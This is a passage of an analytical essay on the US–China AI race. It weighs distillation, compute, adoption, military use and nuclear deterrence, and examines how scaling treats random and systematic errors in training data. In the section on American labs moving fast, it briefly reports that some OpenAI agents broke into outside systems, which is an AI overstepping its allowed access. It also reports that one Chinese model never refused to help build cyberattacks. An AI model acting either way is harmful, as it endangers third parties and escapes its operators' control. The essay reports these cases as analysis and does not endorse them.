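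Distillation is a more direct route. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce them. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

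The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain that model's weakness in cyberattacks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards that restrict help with attacks, and a model trained on their outputs can't copy answers they don't give. A company that distills a carefully trained model also gets some of the benefit of that care, along with the model's mistakes, which makes it different from a rival that trains on whatever it can find.

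Chinese companies can also use chips they don't own. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which predates the rule that took effect in November, points out that no cap applied to the advanced chips Chinese customers could rent in the cloud. Nobody outside the cloud companies appears to know how much Chinese customers rent. If the amount is large, the nine-to-one ratio overstates the American advantage in the compute each side can use.

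### Does China scale without regard to quality?

Arguments for scaling AI quickly often cite a reckless rival. China is a poor example of a rival scaling as fast as possible, since it has far fewer resources to scale with. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's priorities, which have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

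One of these is efficiency. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who say American laboratories use plentiful chips to maximize performance, while Chinese ones take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. CAISI's cost comparison modestly supports this, since DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, though it cost 41% more on one. Openness and practical use are other priorities. Rogelberg (2026) reports that China remains ahead of the United States in installing industrial robots.

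Not all Chinese scientists believe in scaling. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that prominent researchers doubted language models alone would lead to general AI. CSET also found that China was supporting other approaches alongside them. A country that divides its efforts this way may lose the race if scaling decides it, but will be better placed if scaling stalls.

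None of this shows that Chinese developers take care that their data is true. A cheap, open model can have learned as many falsehoods as an expensive, secret one, and censorship of Chinese text raises problems of its own. There is better evidence of care over dangerous material, where Moonshot has been willing to give up some capability. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It did so by removing material about such attacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

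The sacrifice was small, however. The previous model had scored 33% on the same test. AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good as Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June, at attacking three simulated networks. Other Chinese developers have been less strict. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in CAISI's ten tests of building working attacks, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

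American companies have also moved too fast. Parrack notes that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, and that some of these agents broke into outside systems. Chinese laboratories have been weaker at preventing misuse of their models, but the worst known failures of control this year happened at an American company with far more compute. There is at least as much evidence that the United States scales as hard as it can and repairs the damage afterwards as there is that China does.

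### What could lengthen the lead

The United States has begun to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

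Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. This is plausible given the arithmetic above. With costs falling 13-fold a year, lengthening the lag from six months to nine would require roughly halving the compute available to Chinese laboratories. Adding another three months would require halving it again, and each round of controls gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. Stopping distillation might lengthen the lag more, because it would slow the fall in Chinese laboratories' costs as well as cutting their budgets.

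Closed laboratories may also gain from having more customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training on live user feedback as the first clear technical area in which these laboratories could dominate. The developer of an open model often can't see how people use it, because they run it on their own machines. Paying customers also finance the next purchase of chips.

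AI-driven research could lengthen the lead more than any of these, if the compounding argument is right. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of an equally capable rival would do research about 1.9 times as fast. Released models show little sign of a growing lead so far. AISI estimated the gap in cyber tasks at 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026, and its later tests suggest that the gap has broadly held since. Any effect of AI-driven research may be visible only inside American companies, in models that outsiders haven't tested. Parrack thinks the frontier laboratories are not on course to secure such models against theft by a hostile state.

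## Does a lead in AI models turn into military or economic power?

A country can have the best AI models and gain little from them if its factories, hospitals and armed forces don't use them. So premise 2 of the argument for speed, that capability brings power, also depends on adoption. The public American lead is only about six months, so a difference in how fast the two countries adopt AI could easily outweigh it.

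The best-known case for putting adoption first is the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews of the book and Ding's reply.

### What earlier industrial revolutions suggest

Ding compares two explanations of how new technology lets one great power overtake another. In the older one, the winner dominates a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry. Ding's examples, in an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), include British cotton textiles and German chemicals. Ding's own explanation concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which almost any industry can use. The winner is the first country to spread such a technology through most of its economy, even if someone else invented it.

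| Period | Celebrated leading sector | What Ding thinks mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | British textiles | Britain's use of machinery across many trades |
| Second Industrial Revolution | German chemicals | American machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Late 20th century | Japanese consumer electronics | American use of computers throughout the economy |

Both explanations fit the first case, since Britain led in textiles and also spread machinery widely. The other two cases favor the explanation based on widespread adoption. Germany had the leading chemists and Japan had the electronics companies, yet the United States came out ahead in productivity both times. Ding credits training systems that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers, from the night lectures of British mechanics' institutes to American computer science degrees.

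Two cases are limited evidence, and both have other explanations. David Kang, one of the reviewers, argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because its population was so much smaller. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China's today. Daniel Drezner objects that general-purpose technologies may take decades to raise productivity and are hard to identify in advance. Ding accepts that the lag is long.

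A country's economic gain from AI is roughly the share of its economy that uses AI multiplied by how much more productive AI makes the users. If AI makes users 20% more productive but reaches only a fifth of the economy, output rises by 4%. A rival with slightly older models might get only 15% from each user, but if half its economy used them, its output would rise by 7.5%. Slow adoption can therefore reduce a country's gain much more than being six months behind in models.

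Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China in AI because it has more of the software skills that companies need to use the technology. He thinks Washington worries too much about advanced technology leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students would hurt the United States by shrinking its supply of AI engineers.

### Which country is adopting AI faster?

Other writers who put adoption first have reached the opposite conclusion about who is ahead. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) cite Ding's book in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a Stimson Center article, and argue that China may already be years ahead. They point to China's 18 fully automated port terminals, 260 hospitals using DeepSeek's models, and more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. The technology executive Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written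 for the Asia Society, contrasts an American sprint towards general AI with Chinese companies that deploy "good enough" systems on a huge scale.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide the competition into five races. Four are to innovate, to adopt AI in national security, to adopt it in the economy, and to supply the rest of the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they say both countries should avoid. They think the United States leads narrowly in innovation but is in a far more precarious position in the other races. In the economy, they find American companies strong in software but behind in manufacturing.

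The adoption figures don't show a large Chinese lead among ordinary users. China had more than 700 million generative AI users by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), which is about half the population. In the United States, half of adults used it outside work by November 2025 and 41% of workers used it at work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The American figures are seven months older and come from a different kind of survey, so the two countries may well be level. Many of these people use AI only lightly, and the most common use in China was asking it questions.

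Business use is a better guide to productivity, and American firms' use of AI is still limited. Between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the same survey, puts the share at 18%, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share reaches 50% to 60%. But 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

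These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Klaassen and McDonald put adoption at 40% of American and European firms, about twice the Census figure for the United States. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. The Federal Reserve put adoption at around 9% in mid-2025 and about 18% at the end of the year, but some of that apparent doubling must come from the broader question. None of these sources gives a Chinese figure based on the same question.

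The case for a Chinese lead therefore rests mostly on physical industry. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that China's supply chains for electric vehicles, batteries and sensors would help it build robots in large numbers, but also called Waymo and Tesla the industry leaders in self-driving technology. Robots are an uncertain measure of AI adoption, because a machine that repeats the same weld doesn't need a language model. Robot counts also reflect manufacturing more than the rest of the economy, and Ding's theory is about the whole economy. China is probably ahead in automating factories and ports, but the evidence doesn't show that it is years ahead in using AI.

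A country that scales AI carelessly may get its models sooner but take longer to put them to serious use. Klaassen and McDonald argue that people who doubt a system's safety will resist using it, so testing and openness speed up adoption in a democracy. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Low trust hasn't stopped Americans from trying chatbots, but it could matter more in hospitals or power stations, where mistakes do more harm and a manager who distrusts a system can refuse to buy it.

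### From a better model to a stronger army

A new model might find enemy artillery in drone video far better than the old one did, but an army needs more than the model to make use of it. The video has to reach the model, and the target's position has to reach a gun crew, over radio links that the enemy is trying to jam. Someone has to test how often the model mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher. Crews have to learn when to trust it, and commanders have to decide who may approve a shot. If a battery has only enough shells to fire at 40 targets a day and the old model already found 50, a model that finds 200 lets the battery choose better targets but not fire at more.

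The political scientist James Fearon describes these steps in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by the research organisation RAND. Even if advanced AI produced a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, Fearon writes, people would still have to set up factories and production processes and make a thousand small decisions. Making the finished drones useful to an army in combat would take thousands more. The people making these decisions want different things, and each knows facts that the others don't, so a more intelligent machine can't simply calculate the answer.

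Graylin says certification for classified American military networks takes more than 12 months, and cites reports that the armed forces planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was then 20 months old. These reports are second-hand. If they are right, the wait for approval would have more than cancelled the American lead in models, because Chinese laboratories, which are usually six to eight months behind, would have matched that model about a year before the Americans used it to plan those operations.

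How soon an army can use a new capability depends on when its country gets the model and how long the army takes to adopt it. If the United States gets a model six months before China, but its forces take 18 months to adopt it and China's take 12, both armies are ready at the same time. Hegseth tried to shorten the American delay by ordering that new models be made available within 30 days of release. The order can speed up approval, but units must still train and factories must still make the munitions. It also leaves less time to find out when the model fails.

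Nobody has published comparable adoption times for the Chinese military. Kahl and Mitre believe that China's policy of fusing civilian and military development gives it a structural advantage. Graylin adds that Chinese agencies face fewer testing delays, partly because the government reviews models before their public release. But that review is a poor substitute for testing under jamming and fire, and an army that skips such tests may not find a system's faults until it uses the system in battle.

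Early adoption can still decide some wars. Fearon credits drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helping Ukraine hold back Russian advances. He thinks the largest military effect of advanced AI may come from making a country's arms industry far more productive than any other country's. Military power would then depend on the same slow organisational changes as economic power. Cyberattacks are the main exception because they don't require factories.

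### Could one country overwhelm the other?

Slow adoption would matter much less if a single model could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to settle the contest. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument that this could happen. In that argument, general AI would automate most or all labour, and large groups of such systems would speed up science and economic growth. The country that controlled them would turn its economic and technological superiority into military superiority.

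Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this compares the future leader with the wrong opponent. If we number the levels of AI capability, a country at level 30 might easily overwhelm one that still had today's models, but by then its rival would have advanced too, perhaps to level 29. The lead would be decisive only if some level let a country defeat a rival just one level below, or if the leader got many levels ahead, as in their example of reaching level 30 while competitors are still at 15.

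Getting that far ahead would be difficult because a rival could steal the leader's model. If the rival had the skill and the chips to run it, it could nearly catch up overnight. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, leading American laboratories are at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and only level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. If theft failed, a desperate rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

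The best reply to the objection is that gains could compound, so a rival that stays six months behind could still fall several levels behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible but leave the question open.

Even then, the leader would have only six months to use its best models before the rival had them too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who thought AI was unlikely to be turned into military dominance quickly, given the history of other general-purpose technologies. If military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, the leader has to build them, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. A decisive advantage would therefore probably require two unusual things at once, a very fast acceleration in research and a way to win with little manufacturing. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's forces might be such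 a way, but the United States and China could both respond to one with nuclear weapons.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Fearon thinks advanced AI would not let one great power conquer another, mainly because a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can still win.

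A country could escape this situation only with a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or with a nearly perfect defence. If an attacker struck 200 separate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, with an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. On average, two would survive. The attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one to have a 90% chance of destroying them all.

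Better AI might improve an attacker's odds against each target, but Fearon argues that no government could know by how much. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. The defender can add decoys, move its launchers at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack on those systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the defender's government.

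A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. The other side could overwhelm it with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. Fearon adds that if smugglers can bring large amounts of drugs into a country, a determined state could probably bring in a small nuclear device.

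Fearon makes one exception to these arguments, which is AI that lets its owner control the minds of enemy leaders. He doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that case.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried about deterrence. They think AI could help a country locate its rival's missiles and submarines, and that even the impression that it could might push both sides towards hair-trigger alert. Fearon partly agrees. He accepts that AI could weaken today's nuclear forces for a while, and that restoring them would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. His case is weakest on timing, because new software can arrive in months whereas a new submarine takes years. The defender does have quicker options, such as decoys and keeping more weapons on the move. An attacker that had improved its odds would still risk losing its cities to retaliation if its untested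 plan failed.

Nuclear weapons make conquest and the most extreme forms of coercion unlikely, but a country with much better AI could still gain markets, allies, and an edge in a conventional war over territory that neither side considered worth a nuclear exchange. Fearon mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore give a country a real strategic advantage, though not nearly a decisive one.

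### AI that speeds up its own adoption

AI may depend less on newly trained workers to spread than the technologies in Ding's historical cases did. A steam engine couldn't train mechanics and a computer couldn't write its own software, so countries had to wait for schools and universities to produce people who could. A sufficiently capable AI agent could do much of this work itself, such as connecting a hospital's old databases, or rewriting a factory's control software and teaching the staff to use it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in their review whether AI, by replacing workers at an accelerating rate, might become the main driver of its own spread.

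If so, a shortage of engineers would matter less and a shortage of chips would matter more, which would favour the United States. A lead in models would also become more valuable, because the faster both sides adopt new models, the more the result depends on who had the model first. In the earlier example, the American forces took 18 months to adopt a new model and the Chinese forces took 12, which cancelled a six-month American lead. If AI cut both times by two thirds, to six months and four, the Americans would be ready four months before the Chinese.

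Some obstacles would remain because they aren't shortages of skill. An AI agent can redesign a hospital's work in an afternoon, but the doctors may object, and someone has to accept legal responsibility for the agent's mistakes. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, rejects the idea of a decisive advantage and says the United States still has to work out how to get companies and workers to use AI, build more power stations and revive manufacturing. AI can help plan all of these, but it can't do the physical work until robots are much better.

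AI does not yet seem to be speeding up its own adoption across the American economy. In Census data through May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, only a few percentage points more than were already using it. That is ordinary growth for a new technology. But the data predate this autumn's strongest agents, and because they only count firms, they would miss a tenfold increase in use at a firm that already used AI. OpenAI's own staff have increased their use that much, though they know the tools better than almost anyone.

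On present evidence, a six-month lead in AI models matters a lot for finding and fixing software flaws, where adoption can take days. In manufacturing or a land war, where adoption takes years, the lead matters little unless the country also adopts AI at least as fast as its rival. There would be good reason to think the lead matters more if business use of AI began to rise by tens of percentage points a year, or if an army fielded a properly tested model within weeks of its release.

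## When does more scale wash out errors in the data, and when does it fix them in place?

A country that adopts AI models also adopts their mistakes, and scaling the models removes only some of them. Suppose a thousand web pages give the range of a rival's new missile, which is actually 2,000 km. If the writers made independent mistakes, some pages will say 1,800 km and others 2,300 km, and training on more such pages will bring the model's answer closer to 2,000 km. But if 700 of the writers copied a press report that said 3,000 km, training on more pages of the same kind will only make the model more likely to answer 3,000 km.

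Random errors tend to cancel out as data is added because they are independent and point in different directions, but adding more of the same sources doesn't cancel a systematic error, which is a mistake that many sources share. The argument against careless scaling is that a larger model reproduces the errors in its text more firmly, which can only be true of systematic errors.

### What the scaling law leaves out

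Developers plan large training runs with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. Its researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this curve to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on text the model has not seen. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. A, B, α, β and E are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments. A/N^α is the loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

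Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants from 2022 (A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28, E = 1.69), its predicted loss is 0.083 + 0.163 + 1.69, or about 1.94. Doubling the text would reduce the 0.163 to 0.134, and doubling it again would reduce it to 0.111. Further doublings would keep reducing it, by less each time.

The shape of this curve has held up better than its constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, kept the formula and refitted the constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original experiments well, but its predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated to more compute.

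The formula has no term for whether a model's claims are true. A model can lower its loss by repeating mistakes that its sources share, so a laboratory can see the loss fall exactly as the scaling law predicts while the model assigns a higher probability to a false claim.

### Random errors cost data

The formula also treats every token as equally good. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of quality:

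L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Q is the quality of the data, where 1 means perfectly clean. In the experiments, it is the share of training samples that the researchers left undamaged. The exponent γ measures how much the damage matters.

To estimate γ, they trained 63 small models to translate English into German and another 63 to predict English web text. Each set covered three amounts of data and seven levels of quality, with three runs of each combination. They damaged a translation sample by blanking out half of its tokens, and a web page by replacing half of its tokens with random ones. At the lowest quality level, they damaged half of the samples. The web text gave these results.

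| Training tokens | Loss with clean text | Loss with half the samples damaged | Cost of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 |

Damaged samples hurt the model less as the amount of text grew. A model trained on ten billion tokens with half the samples damaged was also better than one trained on one billion clean tokens. A developer with plenty of text and chips could reasonably leave this sort of error in.

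The fitted constants show how much data the damage wastes. Because D^β Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, a damaged collection of D tokens works like a clean collection of D × Q^(γ/β) tokens. For web text, γ and β are almost equal, at 0.401 and 0.396, so damaging half the samples wastes about half the data. For translation they are 0.173 and 0.250, so the same damage wastes about 38% of the data.

In Subramanyam and colleagues' derivation, γ equals β times the theoretical exponent, so γ/β is the figure to compare with theory. They compare γ itself. Theory suggests an exponent of at least 1, and because their values of γ are well below that, they conclude that models are more robust than theory predicts. The ratio γ/β was about 0.7 for the translation models, which makes them somewhat robust, and about 1 for web text, which means a damaged page contributed roughly nothing to training.

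These experiments used small models and gibberish. A page in which half the words are random is easy to tell from a normal page, but a false statement looks just like a true one. Wrong labels are a better model of false statements, and a standard result in learning theory, which Subramanyam and colleagues build on, quantifies how much they impair learning.

Suppose a model learns to answer a yes-or-no question from examples, and someone has flipped a share η of the answers at random. A correct answer pushes the model towards the truth and a flipped one pushes it away, so the average push per example falls from 1 to (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. Chance fluctuations in the average shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so a push half as strong takes four times as many examples to detect. D of these noisy examples are therefore worth D(1 − 2η)² clean ones.

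| Answers flipped at random | Data needed to match clean examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as much |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 50% | no amount is enough |

A large advantage in compute can make up for a moderate amount of random error. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives about 20 tokens per weight as the best ratio for a fixed training budget, so a developer with nine times the compute would train a model three times as large on three times as much text. Three times the data makes up for random flips in about 21% of the examples. If those tokens exist, the American advantage over China in compute would make up for an error rate that is very high by editorial standards.

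When 50% of the answers are flipped, the examples carry no information about the correct answer. Above 50%, a model learns the wrong answer. With 60% flipped, it learns the wrong answer as quickly as it would learn the correct one with 40% flipped.

### When most sources are wrong

A majority vote among sources shows how more data can lead to more error. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with the answer most of its sources give, and each source has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that the majority is right.

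| Number of sources | Each source right 60% of the time | Each source right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In both columns, the model becomes more consistent as it trains on more sources, but it becomes consistently right in the left-hand column and consistently wrong in the right-hand one. The right-hand column shows hardened error, which is a systematic error that a model outputs more consistently or more confidently as developers scale it. The only difference between the two cases is whether a typical source was slightly better or slightly worse than a coin toss.

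Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most sources are wrong, unless too many of them give the same wrong answer. Suppose only 20 of 100 sources name the right general as commander of a rival's northern forces, and the other 80 are spread over 40 other officers. The right name gets 20 votes and each wrong name gets about two. If instead 40 of the 80 repeat the name of the previous commander, that name wins by 40 votes to 20, although the share of wrong sources is the same.

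This also explains why the random words in the web-text experiments did so little harm. Subramanyam and colleagues drew them from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so no single wrong word could appear more often than the right one.

### Why a thousand sources can be worth ten

Sources can also be fairly accurate one by one and still make their errors together. When analysts average n estimates of a quantity, the variance of the average (its typical squared error) is

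σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here σ² is the variance of a single estimate, and ρ, the correlation, measures how far the errors move together. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if every source makes exactly the same error. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes σ²/n, which approaches 0 as more sources are added. If ρ is greater than 0, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ². For example, when ρ is 0.1, averaging a million sources reduces the variance slightly less than averaging ten independent ones.

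The scatter among the sources does not show this. An analyst who assumes the sources are independent will estimate the error of the average from how much they disagree, but an error they share does not add to their disagreement. Suppose each report on the size of a rival's missile stockpile is typically off by 100 missiles, and ρ is 0.1.

| Reports averaged | Typical error of the average | Error that the scatter suggests |
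|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 missiles | 30 missiles |
| 100 | 33 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 1 |

Going from 100 reports to 10,000 hardly improves the estimate but makes it look about ten times more precise. A government that relied on the second column would know roughly how uncertain it was, while one that relied on the third would plan as if it knew the size of the stockpile to within a missile or so. This fault is milder than the one in the voting example, because the estimate doesn't get worse, but it may damage strategic clarity just as much.

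### Can a model outplay its teachers?

Language models sometimes outperform the people they learn from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) trained small models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data included the moves and results, but not the rules or the players' ratings. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than the best players in its training data.

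The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. A language model gives every possible next move a probability, and at temperature 1 it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, so it makes the same blunders as the players it learned from, about as often as they did. Near temperature 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues proved that at temperature 1 a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of players can't beat the best of them, and that lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote. The vote helps because in any given position most weak players avoid the worst blunder, and those who blunder do so in different ways.

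Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. It raised the chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. The share of moves that matched a strong chess program's best choice rose from 23% to 30%.

The vote works only if the players' errors differ. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed, since games by players rated up to 1500 were less varied in the positions the researchers could measure. In their words, a 1000-rated player is like "a noisy 1500 rated player", but a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated one. Stronger players share their remaining misunderstandings, so adding more of their games won't remove them. The proof also assumes that the positions in testing resemble those in training. The result shows that a model can avoid the occasional mistakes of the players it learned from,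 not that it can discover ideas none of them had.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work from chess to facts. It used artificial experts with partly mistaken beliefs, who wrote about a world of invented people and places. When each expert had only 20% of the facts right but all made different mistakes, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

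The researchers accept that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, which makes the vote unreliable. But they found that a model can still learn the truth if people write mostly about what they know. For example, if lawyers write most of the text about law, the model can get the law right even if the rest of the population is wrong about it. In those experiments each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet with enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate.

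This is encouraging for a model that answers questions about law or medicine, but less so for strategy. The people who know most about a rival's war plans usually aren't allowed to publish, so commentators who don't know write most of the public text about those plans. Training on more of that text adds more commentators, many of whom have read each other and may repeat the same errors.

### What happens when models learn from contradictory text?

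The experiments with chess moves and invented facts don't show whether ordinary training inherently favors the truth. If it did, a model might reject even a widespread falsehood because true statements fit together better. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models on math problems that appeared equally often with a right and a wrong solution. In some datasets the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in others they all followed one consistent false rule.

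Krestnikov compared the probability that the model gave to the right solution with the probability it gave to all the wrong ones combined. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%. With the consistent false rule, models of every size scored about 50%, including one with 3 billion weights, so the extra size did not help filter out the falsehood.

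Krestnikov ran a similar test on real text, making false copies of Wikipedia paragraphs by applying the same substitutions throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal numbers of true and false paragraphs preferred the true version of a new paragraph only 46% to 49% of the time.

When the false rule was more common than the truth, the model followed the majority and exaggerated it.

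| Share of training texts that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the model prefers the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

This result is close to what the voting arithmetic predicts, but it comes only from the smallest model, with 3.5 million weights. The most important test for the argument against scaling would be to enlarge the model while keeping the same majority of false solutions in the data. Krestnikov varied model size only when true and false solutions were equally common, and in that case increasing the size neither weakened nor strengthened the falsehood.

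In one exception, the models did prefer the truth to a consistent false rule, which corrupted a single step and left the rest of the calculation correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the text is mathematical. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that more training text alone will lead a model to prefer the truth.

### How a small share of false data can stop progress

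Real collections of text contain a little of everything, so a developer needs to know how much a minority of misleading data can do. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, answered this exactly for linear regression, a simple method that fits a weighted sum of inputs to an output. Some of the training examples follow the true relationship and a share p of them follow a wrong one. When the number of examples n is large, the error is approximately

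σ²d/n + p²c²

In this formula, σ² is the random error in the examples, d is the number of weights to learn, and c² measures how far the wrong relationship is from the true one. More data reduces σ²d/n towards zero but does not change p²c². The paper is about synthetic (model-generated) data, but its definition covers any data that deviate systematically from the truth. The formula therefore also applies to data from people who share a false belief.

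Suppose country A always has nine times as many examples as country B, but 10% of A's examples are systematically false, compared with 2% of B's. We use units in which σ²d is a million and c² is 1,000.

| B's examples | A's examples | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 21.1 | 100.4 |
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| 1 million | 9 million | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 90 million | 10.0 | 0.5 |

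Early on, A's carelessness hardly matters, and its extra data gives it a much better model. Then A reaches its floor of 10, and a hundred times more data barely helps it, while B keeps improving. A can lower the floor only by cleaning its data, and halving the false share would cut the floor to a quarter of its level. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a language model, so the table doesn't show where real models stand. But it does show that if scale beats quality in small experiments, the same may not be true in large ones.

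Dohmatob and colleagues correctly stress that as little as 1% of such data can stop larger training sets from helping, but this is less serious than it sounds. In the table's units, a false share of 1% sets a floor of only 0.1, which a developer would not notice until it had around ten million examples.

Their findings about model size come closest to supporting the idea that larger models make inherited errors worse. In a simplified model of a neural network, increasing the size worsened the damage from poor data when training examples outnumbered adjustable weights. When weights outnumbered examples, increasing the size could reduce the damage, though never to zero. The researchers saw a similar reversal when they trained language models of 12, 18 and 24 layers on stories written by another model. The larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

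Large language models usually train on many more tokens than they have weights, which would put them in the range where a larger model makes the problem worse. But the comparison is loose, because the proof concerns regression, the largest language model in the experiment had only 204 million weights, and all of the training text in that test was synthetic. A frontier model is thousands of times larger and learns mainly from data that isn't synthetic. The result is a reason to check whether errors harden in large models, but it is weak evidence that they do.

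### Models that learn from other models

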